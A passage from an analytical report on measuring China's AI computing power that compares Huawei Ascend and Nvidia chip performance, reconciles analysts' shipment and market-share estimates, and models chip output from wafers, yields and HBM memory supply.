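| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT (tokens/s) | Nvidia B200 (tokens/s) | Ascend as % of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
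| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With 8 users per chip, neither chip is fully used, and the Ascend reaches 93% of the B200's speed. That is well above the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, so something other than bandwidth, probably delays between steps, must be limiting the B200 at this load. An operator would rarely run so few users per chip, because each token would be very expensive. The commentary matches DeepSeek's live speed of 138 tokens per second to the row for 64 users, where the Ascend reaches 47% of the B200's speed. This match is a guess, since DeepSeek did not publish the number of users per chip.

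In prefill, the Ascend reached 37–38% of the B200's speed at every batch size. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, so a result near 22% would have been less surprising. The commentary's explanation is that the B200 was not using its full arithmetic capacity either, because DeepSeek had arranged the work to respond quickly and limit communication between chips.

These are the most useful Ascend measurements so far, because one company tuned the same model for both makers' hardware and served real customers with it. But they cover only one model and only the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory. Epoch AI expects about 320,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei produces in 2026 to be 950DTs. The 950PR has 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth and would do much worse in decode. The results are also weak evidence about training, where chips must exchange far more data and keep working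 together for weeks.

Independent checks are scarce. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark that tests chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI on long tasks, but that comparison lists no Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis does publish low-level tests of the Ascend 950PR's memory and arithmetic.

### Defects and software

Some Ascends fall short of their specification when they leave the factory. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of the Ascend 950's logic dies and memory stacks meet the target, because of defects or weak performance. Huawei grades both the dies and the memory and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies, whereas Nvidia grades only the dies. The 950 therefore comes in many versions under two names, as with the 910B.

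This may explain why the sources disagree about the 950's speed. Epoch AI uses 1,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, while 钛媒体 gives 804 as Huawei's official figure for the 950DT. The lower speed would reduce the conversion factor from 0.51 to 0.41. Using the lower factor for every Ascend 950 in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would cut Huawei's total from 880,000 H100e to about 775,000.

How much of the remaining speed a developer gets depends on software. Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's equivalent, CANN (first released in 2018), contain the tools and low-level routines that turn a model into instructions for the chip. Epoch AI notes that the choice of serving software can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a hundredfold improvement in 26 days as engineers tuned a new DeepSeek model. A benchmark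 from the week of a model's release may therefore mostly measure how much tuning each chip has had.

Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's ecosystem is. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and cites DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Ascend chips despite help from Huawei's engineers. Shan and Patel, however, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed".

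Both can be right because they describe different users. DeepSeek has rewritten much of the software itself. In September it released six Ascend components, each matching a tool it had already published for Nvidia chips. 赵 reports that DeepSeek's routine for the attention step, in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, now uses 98.5% of the Ascend's available arithmetic capacity in prefill and 86.1% in decode. The routine runs at 425 TFLOP/s in prefill, compared with 1,350 on a B200. More tuning can add little to that prefill speed, so nearly all the difference must come from the hardware. A company without DeepSeek's engineers would probably see a larger gap.

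### Linking many weak chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. The CloudMatrix 384 spreads its 384 chips over 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. At the usual conversion factors, the Huawei system has about 300 H100e and the Nvidia system about 180. The Huawei system also has roughly twice the total memory bandwidth.

The case for this approach is strongest for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts", for each token. In a larger system each chip holds fewer experts, so it reads less from memory at each step. In DeepSeek's tests, spreading the experts over 64 chips gave higher output than spreading them over 8. Huawei says the messages between chips are mostly tiny, so low latency matters more than high bandwidth. Each CloudMatrix chip can also send 0.4 TB/s to any other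 chip in the system, while Nvidia's chips can send 0.9 TB/s within a rack but only 0.1 TB/s between racks.

Epoch AI doubts that the advantage lasts as the systems grow. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips, too many for all of them to communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps communication local. Huawei advertises 1 TB/s per chip, but this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the company has not published the figures needed to tell how much gets across it. Larger systems also use more power and have more parts that can fail. According to DeepSeek's documentation, once memory bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck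 for a mixture-of-experts model, spreading the experts across more chips only adds communication.

System totals, like chip ratings, need to be compared with the H100 at the same precision. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gives 120 exaFLOP/s for a later Atlas cluster of 15,488 chips. That is 7.7 PFLOP/s per chip, nearly four times the Ascend 950's 4-bit speed, so it is almost certainly a 4-bit figure too. Dividing the total by the H100's 8-bit speed would give about 61,000 H100e. If the chip is half as fast at 8 bits, the correct number is about 30,000.

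System size matters less for a national total than Huawei's argument suggests. A CloudMatrix can outperform an NVL72, but it uses more than five times as many chips, leaving fewer for the country's other systems. Good system design lets developers use a larger fraction of each chip's rated speed, and the domestic share should rise only by that amount.

### Which unit answers which question

The table applies each unit to an invented fleet of 200,000 Ascend 950DTs and 100,000 B200s. The measured rows use the ratios from DeepSeek's charts.

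| Unit | One 950DT in B200s | Domestic share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed (H100e) | 0.22 | 31% | How much training or prompt processing could the chips do at full use? |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.50 | 50% | How fast could they generate text when reading memory is the bottleneck? |
| Measured prefill | 0.37 | 42% | How many new prompts can DeepSeek process? |
| Measured decode, 64 users per chip | 0.47 | 48% | How much text can DeepSeek generate while keeping responses fast? |
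| Measured decode, 256 users per chip | 0.36 | 42% | How much can it generate when low cost matters more than speed? |

A unit based on measured performance is the best choice for a service that resembles the test. Analysts cannot yet use one to calculate a national share, because nobody has published comparable measurements for most of the chips in China. H100e remains the most practical unit for calculating that share and the most suitable for questions about training. For questions about running models, an analyst should also report the domestic share of memory bandwidth, particularly when H20s make up much of the foreign supply.

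## Counting chips from company accounts and analysts' estimates

Calculating the domestic share also requires the number of chips of each model, and the evidence for these numbers is very uneven. Cambricon states in its annual report how many chips it sold. Nvidia and AMD report revenue, from which analysts can work out how many chips they sold. Huawei discloses no Ascend shipments, and the smaller Chinese designers publish only scattered figures. Market research firms estimate the missing numbers but rarely explain their methods.

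### Legal Nvidia and AMD sales

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells from the "compute" revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for its data-centre business. This revenue excludes networking equipment sold separately. Epoch AI splits it among chip models, mostly using executives' comments on earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by an average price taken from press and analyst reports.

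The H20 shows how this works, because Nvidia made it only for China. The table applies the method in simplified form.

| | February 2024 – January 2025 | February – April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's compute revenue | $102.3 billion | |
| H20 revenue | about 13%, or $13.3 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Average price | $12,200 | $11,400 |
| H20s sold | 1.09 million | 0.40 million |

The total of 1.49 million is almost exactly ChinaTalk's figure, which uses Epoch AI's data. The main weakness is the uncertain price. Epoch AI considers prices from $10,000 to $15,000 plausible for 2024 and from $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025, so the total could be between 1.24 million and 1.79 million. Reuters reported a similar estimate from other analysts of about a million H20s and more than $12 billion in revenue for 2024.

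Epoch AI could check its model against figures from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In late 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two dies in each chip separately. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

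The two errors nearly cancel in units, leaving the model's total 2% too low. In computing power it is about 7% too low, because a Blackwell in one of Nvidia's usual rack systems equals about 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, or assumed slightly too high a price for Blackwells. The check still supports the general method. It is a weaker test of the Chinese figures, since Huang's totals excluded China and the prices of China-only models come from a few press reports.

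Among the chips that Nvidia sold before the H20, ChinaTalk's count is least certain for the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and China's share of the sales is an estimate. ChinaTalk puts all legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. It is more confident in this number than in any other part of its estimate of China's computing power. Nvidia's later sales of H200s to China, in the quarter to October 2026, would add about 70,000 H100e.

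AMD's AI chip sales are harder to estimate because the company reports them together with sales of its ordinary server processors. Epoch AI relies on AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and estimates their share of data-centre revenue each quarter. For the second quarter of 2025, that estimate ranges from 25% to 40%. Epoch AI also doubts that AMD shipped many MI308Xs, the version it designed for China, before US controls blocked them in April 2025. But AMD chips account for 22,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count, so doubling that figure would raise the legal total by only 5%.

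### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon is the best-documented Chinese chip designer. Its annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025, but this total includes "edge" chips, which are small processors for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI removes them from the total in four steps.

1. **Total sales in 2024.** Cambricon reported that unit sales grew 201.57% in 2025, so it must have sold 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 = 38,943 chips in 2024.
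2. **Edge chips in 2024.** Production grew 409.84% to 127,673 chips in 2025, which implies 25,042 in 2024. Epoch AI treats these as Siyuan 590s and the remaining 13,901 chips sold as edge chips.
3. **Edge chips in 2025.** Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip. At the same price, the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 represents about 7,200 chips.
4. **Siyuan 590s in 2025.** Subtracting the edge chips from total sales leaves about 110,000.

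The second step is the least reliable because it compares chips produced with chips sold. But independent estimates also put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue that year and reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips, or 80% of 25,042.

The price assumed for edge chips hardly affects the result. If that price had halved in 2025, Cambricon would have sold 14,400 edge chips and 103,000 Siyuan 590s. If Cambricon had sold no edge chips, the number of Siyuan 590s would be only 7% higher than Epoch AI's estimate.

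Revenue alone would have given a less accurate count. Cambricon earned 6.48 billion yuan from data-centre products in 2025, or about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per Siyuan 590. The 2024 price was only about 46,600 yuan, perhaps because ByteDance had negotiated a large discount as the first big buyer. An analyst who divided 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have counted 139,000 chips, 26% too many. Estimates based on Nvidia's sales could contain the same error, and there are no Chinese unit figures to check them against.

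ChinaTalk reports that Cambricon has sold 170,000 chips in total, compared with about 135,000 for 2024 and 2025 in Epoch AI's data. Older models or sales in early 2026 might explain the difference of about 9,000 H100e.

### Huawei's undisclosed shipments

Huawei matters far more to the total, and analysts disagree about how many Ascends it ships. Epoch AI collected estimates from news organisations, the brokerage Bernstein, the research firm SemiAnalysis and the US Commerce Department. The table's last column converts each estimate to H100e at 0.34 per 910B and 0.78 per 910C, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. Epoch AI's own totals come from its simulation.

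| Year | Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Financial Times | 200,000 | | 70,000 |
| 2024 | 36Kr | 400,000 | | 140,000 |
| 2024 | Bernstein | 450,000 | | 150,000 |
| 2024 | SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 190,000 |
| 2024 | **Epoch AI** | 400,000 | 50,000 | **180,000** |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | 200,000 in all | | 70,000–160,000 |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | | 300,000 | 230,000 |
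| 2025 | Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| 2025 | **Epoch AI** | 200,000 | 600,000 | **530,000** |

Analysts disagree partly about how many of each model Huawei made. Bernstein's 2025 estimate is 13% below SemiAnalysis's in units but 30% below it in computing power, because Bernstein counts far fewer 910Cs. Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis on the 910C because SemiAnalysis gives a much more detailed analysis, while press reports of the other estimates don't show how they were calculated.

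Huawei was still using imported dies and memory in 2025, so Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely within China. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) rejects the figure as a count of all Ascends. It estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. A 910C uses two dies, so these could in principle have supplied over 1.4 million 910Cs.

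Some of the numbers were also targets or forecasts. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported target of 400,000 Ascends for 2025. SemiAnalysis published its estimate of 805,000 in September, with almost four months of the year left.

Later evidence supports the higher estimates. IDC, an American market research company, put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 chips, according to *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes*, a news report. That is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's forecast, although IDC may have drawn on some of the same information.

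Revenue is another check on these estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. Spread over 805,000 chips, this is about $9,300 each, slightly more than Cambricon charged for the weaker Siyuan 590. Spread over Bernstein's 700,000 chips, it is $10,700 each, which is also plausible. Spread over 200,000 chips, it is $37,500 each, more than Nvidia charged for most H100s. Revenue therefore rules out the lowest estimate but can't show which of the other two is right. The price per chip would be different if the revenue includes whole servers, or if Huawei kept many chips for its own data centres.

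The 2025 estimates from Bernstein and the Commerce Department both fall below Epoch AI's 90% interval, which starts at 450,000 H100e. The interval therefore reflects how uncertain someone who broadly trusts SemiAnalysis would be about Huawei's chips. Giving Bernstein the same weight as SemiAnalysis would lower the bottom of the range to below 400,000.

### The smaller designers

ChinaTalk has the most complete list of the other Chinese designers. T-Head belongs to Alibaba, and Kunlunxin is Baidu's chip business. The table shows ChinaTalk's cumulative figures beside the IDC figures for 2025 shipments that *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes* reports. For Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar, that report gives only percentages of the Chinese vendors' total of 1.65 million, so their unit numbers are approximate.

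| Designer | Cumulative units | Cumulative H100e | H100e per chip | Units shipped in 2025 (IDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 | 116,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 | 80,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 | |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 | 50,000 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | 0.15 | |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 | 65,000 |
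| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 | |
| **Total** | **1,025,000** | **160,000** | **0.16** | |

These eight companies account for 42% of the Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's count but only 18% of the computing power. Huawei accounts for 51% of the chips and 78% of the computing power. Counting domestic chips by unit therefore makes the industry look much less dependent on Huawei than it is.

Several of the cumulative figures are out of date. ChinaTalk's numbers for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around mid-2025. IDC estimates that MetaX shipped more than twice as many chips in 2025 alone as ChinaTalk gives for the company's whole history.

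Company accounts show how fast some of these designers have grown since. Moore Threads' revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million), up 147% on a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to company results reported in Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). If all of that came from AI chips sold at Cambricon's 2025 price, it would equal about 30,000 chips, more than ChinaTalk's cumulative count. At 0.15 H100e each, those chips would add only about 4,400 H100e, so even large errors in the smaller companies' unit counts have little effect on the national total.

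### Market shares in the press

Most people who read about China's chip market see percentages from research firms, and these vary enormously.

| Firm | Period | Nvidia | Chinese designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | First half of 2025 | 62% | 35% |
| IDC | 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 47–66% |
| Bernstein, as reported in December 2025 | 2025 | 54% | |
| Bernstein, as reported in June 2026 | 2025 | about 40% | Huawei about 40% |
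| Bernstein | 2026 (forecast) | 8% | Huawei about 50% |
| TrendForce | 2026 (forecast) | 21% for all foreign suppliers | 79% |

IDC counts cards regardless of their speed. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* puts IDC's 2025 total at about 4 million cards: 2.2 million from Nvidia, 160,000 from AMD and 1.65 million from Chinese vendors. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports 678,000 cards from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei. T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%, which brings these four and Huawei to 47%. The remaining 19% is split between AMD and smaller Chinese vendors in unknown proportions, so the domestic share by units could be as high as 66%.

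Converting these shares into computing power requires knowing which Nvidia cards IDC counted. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, notes that IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include the B200 and B300. Nvidia's 678,000 cards would come to about 100,000 H100e if all were H20s and 1.5 million if all were B200s. Huawei's 572,000 chips come to between 290,000 and 450,000 H100e, depending on the mix of 950s and 910Cs. Huawei could therefore have supplied anywhere from less than a fifth to over four times as much computing power as Nvidia.

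IDC is probably counting many cheaper Nvidia cards. Its 2026 figure was 44% lower than a year earlier, which implies 1.2 million Nvidia cards in the first half of 2025 and about a million in the second half. Official H20 sales had mostly stopped by then, so other products or channels must have supplied most of that million. Invest in China's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* also cites IDC's estimate that the AI server market was worth $16 billion in the first half of 2025, when vendors shipped 1.9 million units. That is $8,400 per unit, less than the price of an H20 alone, even though the $16 billion covers whole servers. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's lower-grade data-centre cards and gaming chips, which may be why its count is so much smaller. Smuggled chips and old stock held by resellers could also explain part of the gap.

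The same problem may affect AMD. IDC counts 160,000 AMD cards in 2025, five times as many as all the MI308Xs in ChinaTalk's count. At the $10,000 to $15,000 that AMD charged for the similar MI300X, those cards would have brought in $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that AMD earned only about $4 billion to $5 billion from AI chips worldwide in the first three quarters of that year. Such large sales to China are unlikely, since US controls applied from April.

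Bernstein's estimates have also changed. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported that Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 54% for 2025, down from 66% in 2024. By June 2026, Bernstein's figure for 2025 was about 40%, roughly level with Huawei, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story. It is unclear from the story whether Bernstein counts units or revenue. Bernstein's forecast of 8% for Nvidia in 2026 is far below the 34% that IDC found for the first half, but both could be right if Bernstein counts revenue or leaves out cheap cards.

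Large price differences distort a share measured by revenue. The table uses Epoch AI's average prices for Nvidia and Cambricon. Huawei's price is its reported 2025 revenue divided by Epoch AI's estimate of its output.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (2024) | $12,200 | 0.15 | $81,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 (2025) | $8,500 | 0.26 | $33,000 |
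| Nvidia H100 (2024) | $28,200 | 1.00 | $28,000 |
| Huawei Ascends (2025) | $9,400 | 0.66 | $14,000 |

A Chinese company that spent a million dollars on H20s got less than a fifth of the peak arithmetic speed it would have got from Ascends. It was paying largely for the H20's memory bandwidth and Nvidia's software. A revenue share would therefore have understated the domestic share of computing power when H20s dominated legal imports. It would overstate the domestic share if Chinese buyers could get Nvidia's best chips at normal prices, because the newest Blackwells deliver far more arithmetic per dollar than the Siyuan 590.

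Forecasts in dollars are even harder to convert. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach $67 billion by 2030, Tom's Hardware reports. At the prices in the table, that would buy between 800,000 and 4.7 million H100e, and prices will have changed by then.

None of these percentages measures the stock of chips in China. IDC's figures for early 2026, for example, exclude the 1.5 million H20s and 1.25 million Ascends that ChinaTalk counts from earlier years.

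### In-house chips

TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, counts chips that internet companies design for themselves separately from those of domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that domestic suppliers will have 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, internet companies' own designs 23%, and foreign suppliers 21%, compared with 46%, 20% and 34% in 2025. The share for all domestic designers in 2026 is therefore 79%, because the 56% excludes internet companies' own designs.

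IDC instead lists T-Head and Kunlunxin among the vendors, even though Alibaba and Baidu use many of the chips themselves. Adding TrendForce's in-house category to IDC's Chinese total would count those chips twice. In-house chips are also hard to estimate from revenue. When Alibaba installs a T-Head chip in its own data centre, no outside customer pays for it, and Alibaba sets any internal price.

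### Production, delivery and old models

Counts also differ because analysts count chips at different stages between the factory and the data centre. Cambricon made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, so a production count would be 9% higher than a sales count. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they forecast only 805,000 finished Ascends because Huawei lacked the memory for the rest.

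Sales targets can be even further from deliveries. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that Cambricon was aiming to sell 500,000 chips in 2026. The 5% share that IDC gives Cambricon for the first half is about 100,000 chips, so the company would have to sell four times as many in the second half to reach its target. Sales may well speed up, since its next chip, the Siyuan 690, was not due to enter mass production until the second half.

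Research firms also draw the line between AI chips and lesser products in different places. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication and research firm, forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million "high-end" cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136%. This implies about 900,000 in 2025, a little over half of IDC's 1.65 million. If Huawei shipped 805,000, as SemiAnalysis estimates, all other Chinese designers together would have shipped fewer than 100,000 high-end chips, which is less than Cambricon alone sold. DIGITIMES must either have a lower figure for Huawei or exclude many of the chips that IDC counts.

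Huawei's switch from the 910C to the 950, which has a lower conversion factor, complicates comparisons even within 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the company planned to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that year but expected full-scale shipments only in the second half. Its first-half shipments were therefore probably mostly older chips, and in the second half unit sales could rise much faster than H100e.

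### Who benefits from a high or low figure

Many of the organisations that publish these numbers have a stake in them. Huang said on a podcast in 2026 that Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero", while arguing that US export policy had largely backfired. In its annual filing, Nvidia more cautiously described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre computing market and left such sales out of its outlook, Tom's Hardware reports.

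IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia cards in the first half of 2026 contradicts Huang's figure of zero, if he meant it literally. But at H20 prices those cards would have cost about $8 billion, a huge sum for a market that Nvidia was leaving out of its forecasts. Most likely, Huang meant official sales of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips, while IDC counted a much wider range of products arriving by more routes. Nvidia later resumed those official sales for a time, selling H200s under licence.

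Huang also often says that Nvidia had a 95% share before the export controls. This figure has the same political use, since a large loss makes a stronger case against the controls. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* calls it hard to verify. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of China's AI computing power at that time at 90%, so Huang's figure is probably not far off.

Chinese designers that want to attract investors have reason to overstate their sales, although audited accounts limit how much they can. Huawei has more reason to say little about its production, because a detailed figure would help US officials work out how many foreign dies and memory chips it had obtained. The Commerce Department administers the export controls, and a low estimate of Huawei's output makes them look more successful.

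## Estimating output from wafers, yields and memory

Analysts can also estimate Huawei's output without sales figures. They estimate how much silicon and memory the company can get, then work out how many chips it could finish with them. The same method can produce forecasts. However, it needs about half a dozen inputs, and several are little better than guesses.

### From wafers to finished chips

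Every AI chip needs both logic dies and memory, so the calculation follows the two separately until packaging joins them.

1. Multiply the logic wafers that the foundry starts each month by the number of dies on a wafer and by the yield, the fraction of dies that work. Divide by the number of logic dies in each chip, which is two for the Ascend 910C and 950.
2. Do the same for memory wafers, with a further loss when the maker stacks the memory dies. Divide by the number of stacks in each chip.
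3. Take the smaller of the two results, because the scarcer part sets the output.
4. Subtract the chips that fail during packaging.
5. Allow for the months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

Yield depends heavily on the size of the die. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. The simplest formula is:

Yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

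Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei smartphone processor, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The table also applies the formula to Huawei's AI chips, using a 300 mm wafer and allowing for the space lost at its edge.

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
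| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Very large die | 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 |

At these yields, one wafer supplies about 25 Ascend 950s (13 H100e in total) or seven 910Cs (6 H100e). The 950's smaller dies made it slower at 8 bits than the 910C, but they could more than double the computing power Huawei gets from each wafer. The actual gain may differ because the 950 uses a newer manufacturing process, which may have more defects, and because Huawei can sell some imperfect dies in lower-grade chips.

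The next example adds memory, for a chip like the Ascend 950DT with two logic dies and four memory stacks. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) models CXMT's yield at about 35% for individual memory dies and 70% for stacking them eight high. The example uses those yields, but the wafer numbers and the 600 memory dies per wafer are invented.

| | Logic | Memory |
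|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Working dies per wafer | 50 | 600 × 35% = 210 |
| Working dies | 250,000 | 2.1 million |
| Finished stacks | | 2.1 million ÷ 8 × 70% = 184,000 |
| Chips supported | 125,000 | 46,000 |

Memory limits output to 46,000 chips, or about 37,000 if 80% survive packaging. There are already enough logic wafers to double output if the memory supply doubled, so adding wafers alone would not increase it.

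Epoch AI assumes that Huawei needs five months to turn a new wafer into a finished chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. The delay barely changes the output estimate when production is steady, but changes it a great deal for memory lines that are growing several-fold in a year.

### How many dies SMIC can make

SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on 7 nm-class processes. IAPS explains that such names describe a manufacturing generation and no longer match any physical dimension on the chip. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. This slows production and adds risk. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC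 process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues nevertheless argued that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity. They forecast that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with the memory it would actually have.

Reaching the higher number would take at least 10 million logic dies. If SMIC gave Huawei all of the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that the analysts expected for 2026, a yield of 17% would be enough, which is close to the 18% in the first table. But SMIC would have no capacity left for smartphone processors or other companies' AI chips. With 20,000 wafers a month, the most that the analysts' baseline scenario requires, the yield would have to be 52%.

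Patel and colleagues also write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". That is too high for dies of the 910C's size, since 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million of them, even with no defects. At an 18% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would produce about 3.4 million working dies a year, so the claim is more plausible as an annual figure.

Later reports give much lower capacities. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, and Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites the bank UBS.

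| Source | What it counts | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 by end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | All of China, 7 nm and 5 nm | Under 20,000; target of 100,000 within one to two years |
| UBS | All of China, 22/28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 |

UBS includes older processes, so its figure for 7 nm alone would be even lower. That is hard to reconcile with the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues call conservative. Other factories add little so far. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry, should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

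The disagreement affects whether memory is the scarcest part. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would take about 4,400 wafers a month at the yields in the first table and with 20% packaging losses. It also includes 430,000 910Cs, which would take another 6,300 if SMIC had to make all of their dies. The total is less than a fifth of SMIC's capacity on the high estimate but more than half of China's capacity on the low one. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate constraint than design ability. If Nikkei's sources are right, a modest increase in memory supply could leave Huawei short of logic dies instead.

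### Foreign dies in the 910C

Huawei relied on other suppliers besides SMIC for its earlier chips. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company.

That sum is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2.9 million TSMC dies. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, it would buy 50,000 wafers, enough for about 4 million dies of the size used in the 910C. A 72% yield, which is plausible for TSMC's mature process, would then give 2.9 million working dies.

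A teardown shows where the parts in the examined chips came from, but not how many 910Cs used SMIC dies. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggests that TSMC may have made nearly all the dies for the 910B and 910C. He points out that Huawei's 2026 chips are less powerful than the 910C, which would make sense if SMIC struggled to make the larger die. It would also make sense if Huawei chose a smaller die to get more chips from each wafer.

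### The stockpile of foreign memory

Huawei built up its memory supply in the same period. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. The United States announced its memory controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that December, for about $1.4 billion.

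A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if Huawei got them all and wasted none. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of chips survive packaging. It then subtracts the memory that Huawei had used by the end of 2025.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that reached Huawei | 13 million × 16 GB × 80% | 166.4 million GB |
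| Used in 300,000 910Bs | 300,000 × 64 GB ÷ 80% | 24.0 million GB |
| Used in 610,000 910Cs | 610,000 × 128 GB ÷ 80% | 97.6 million GB |
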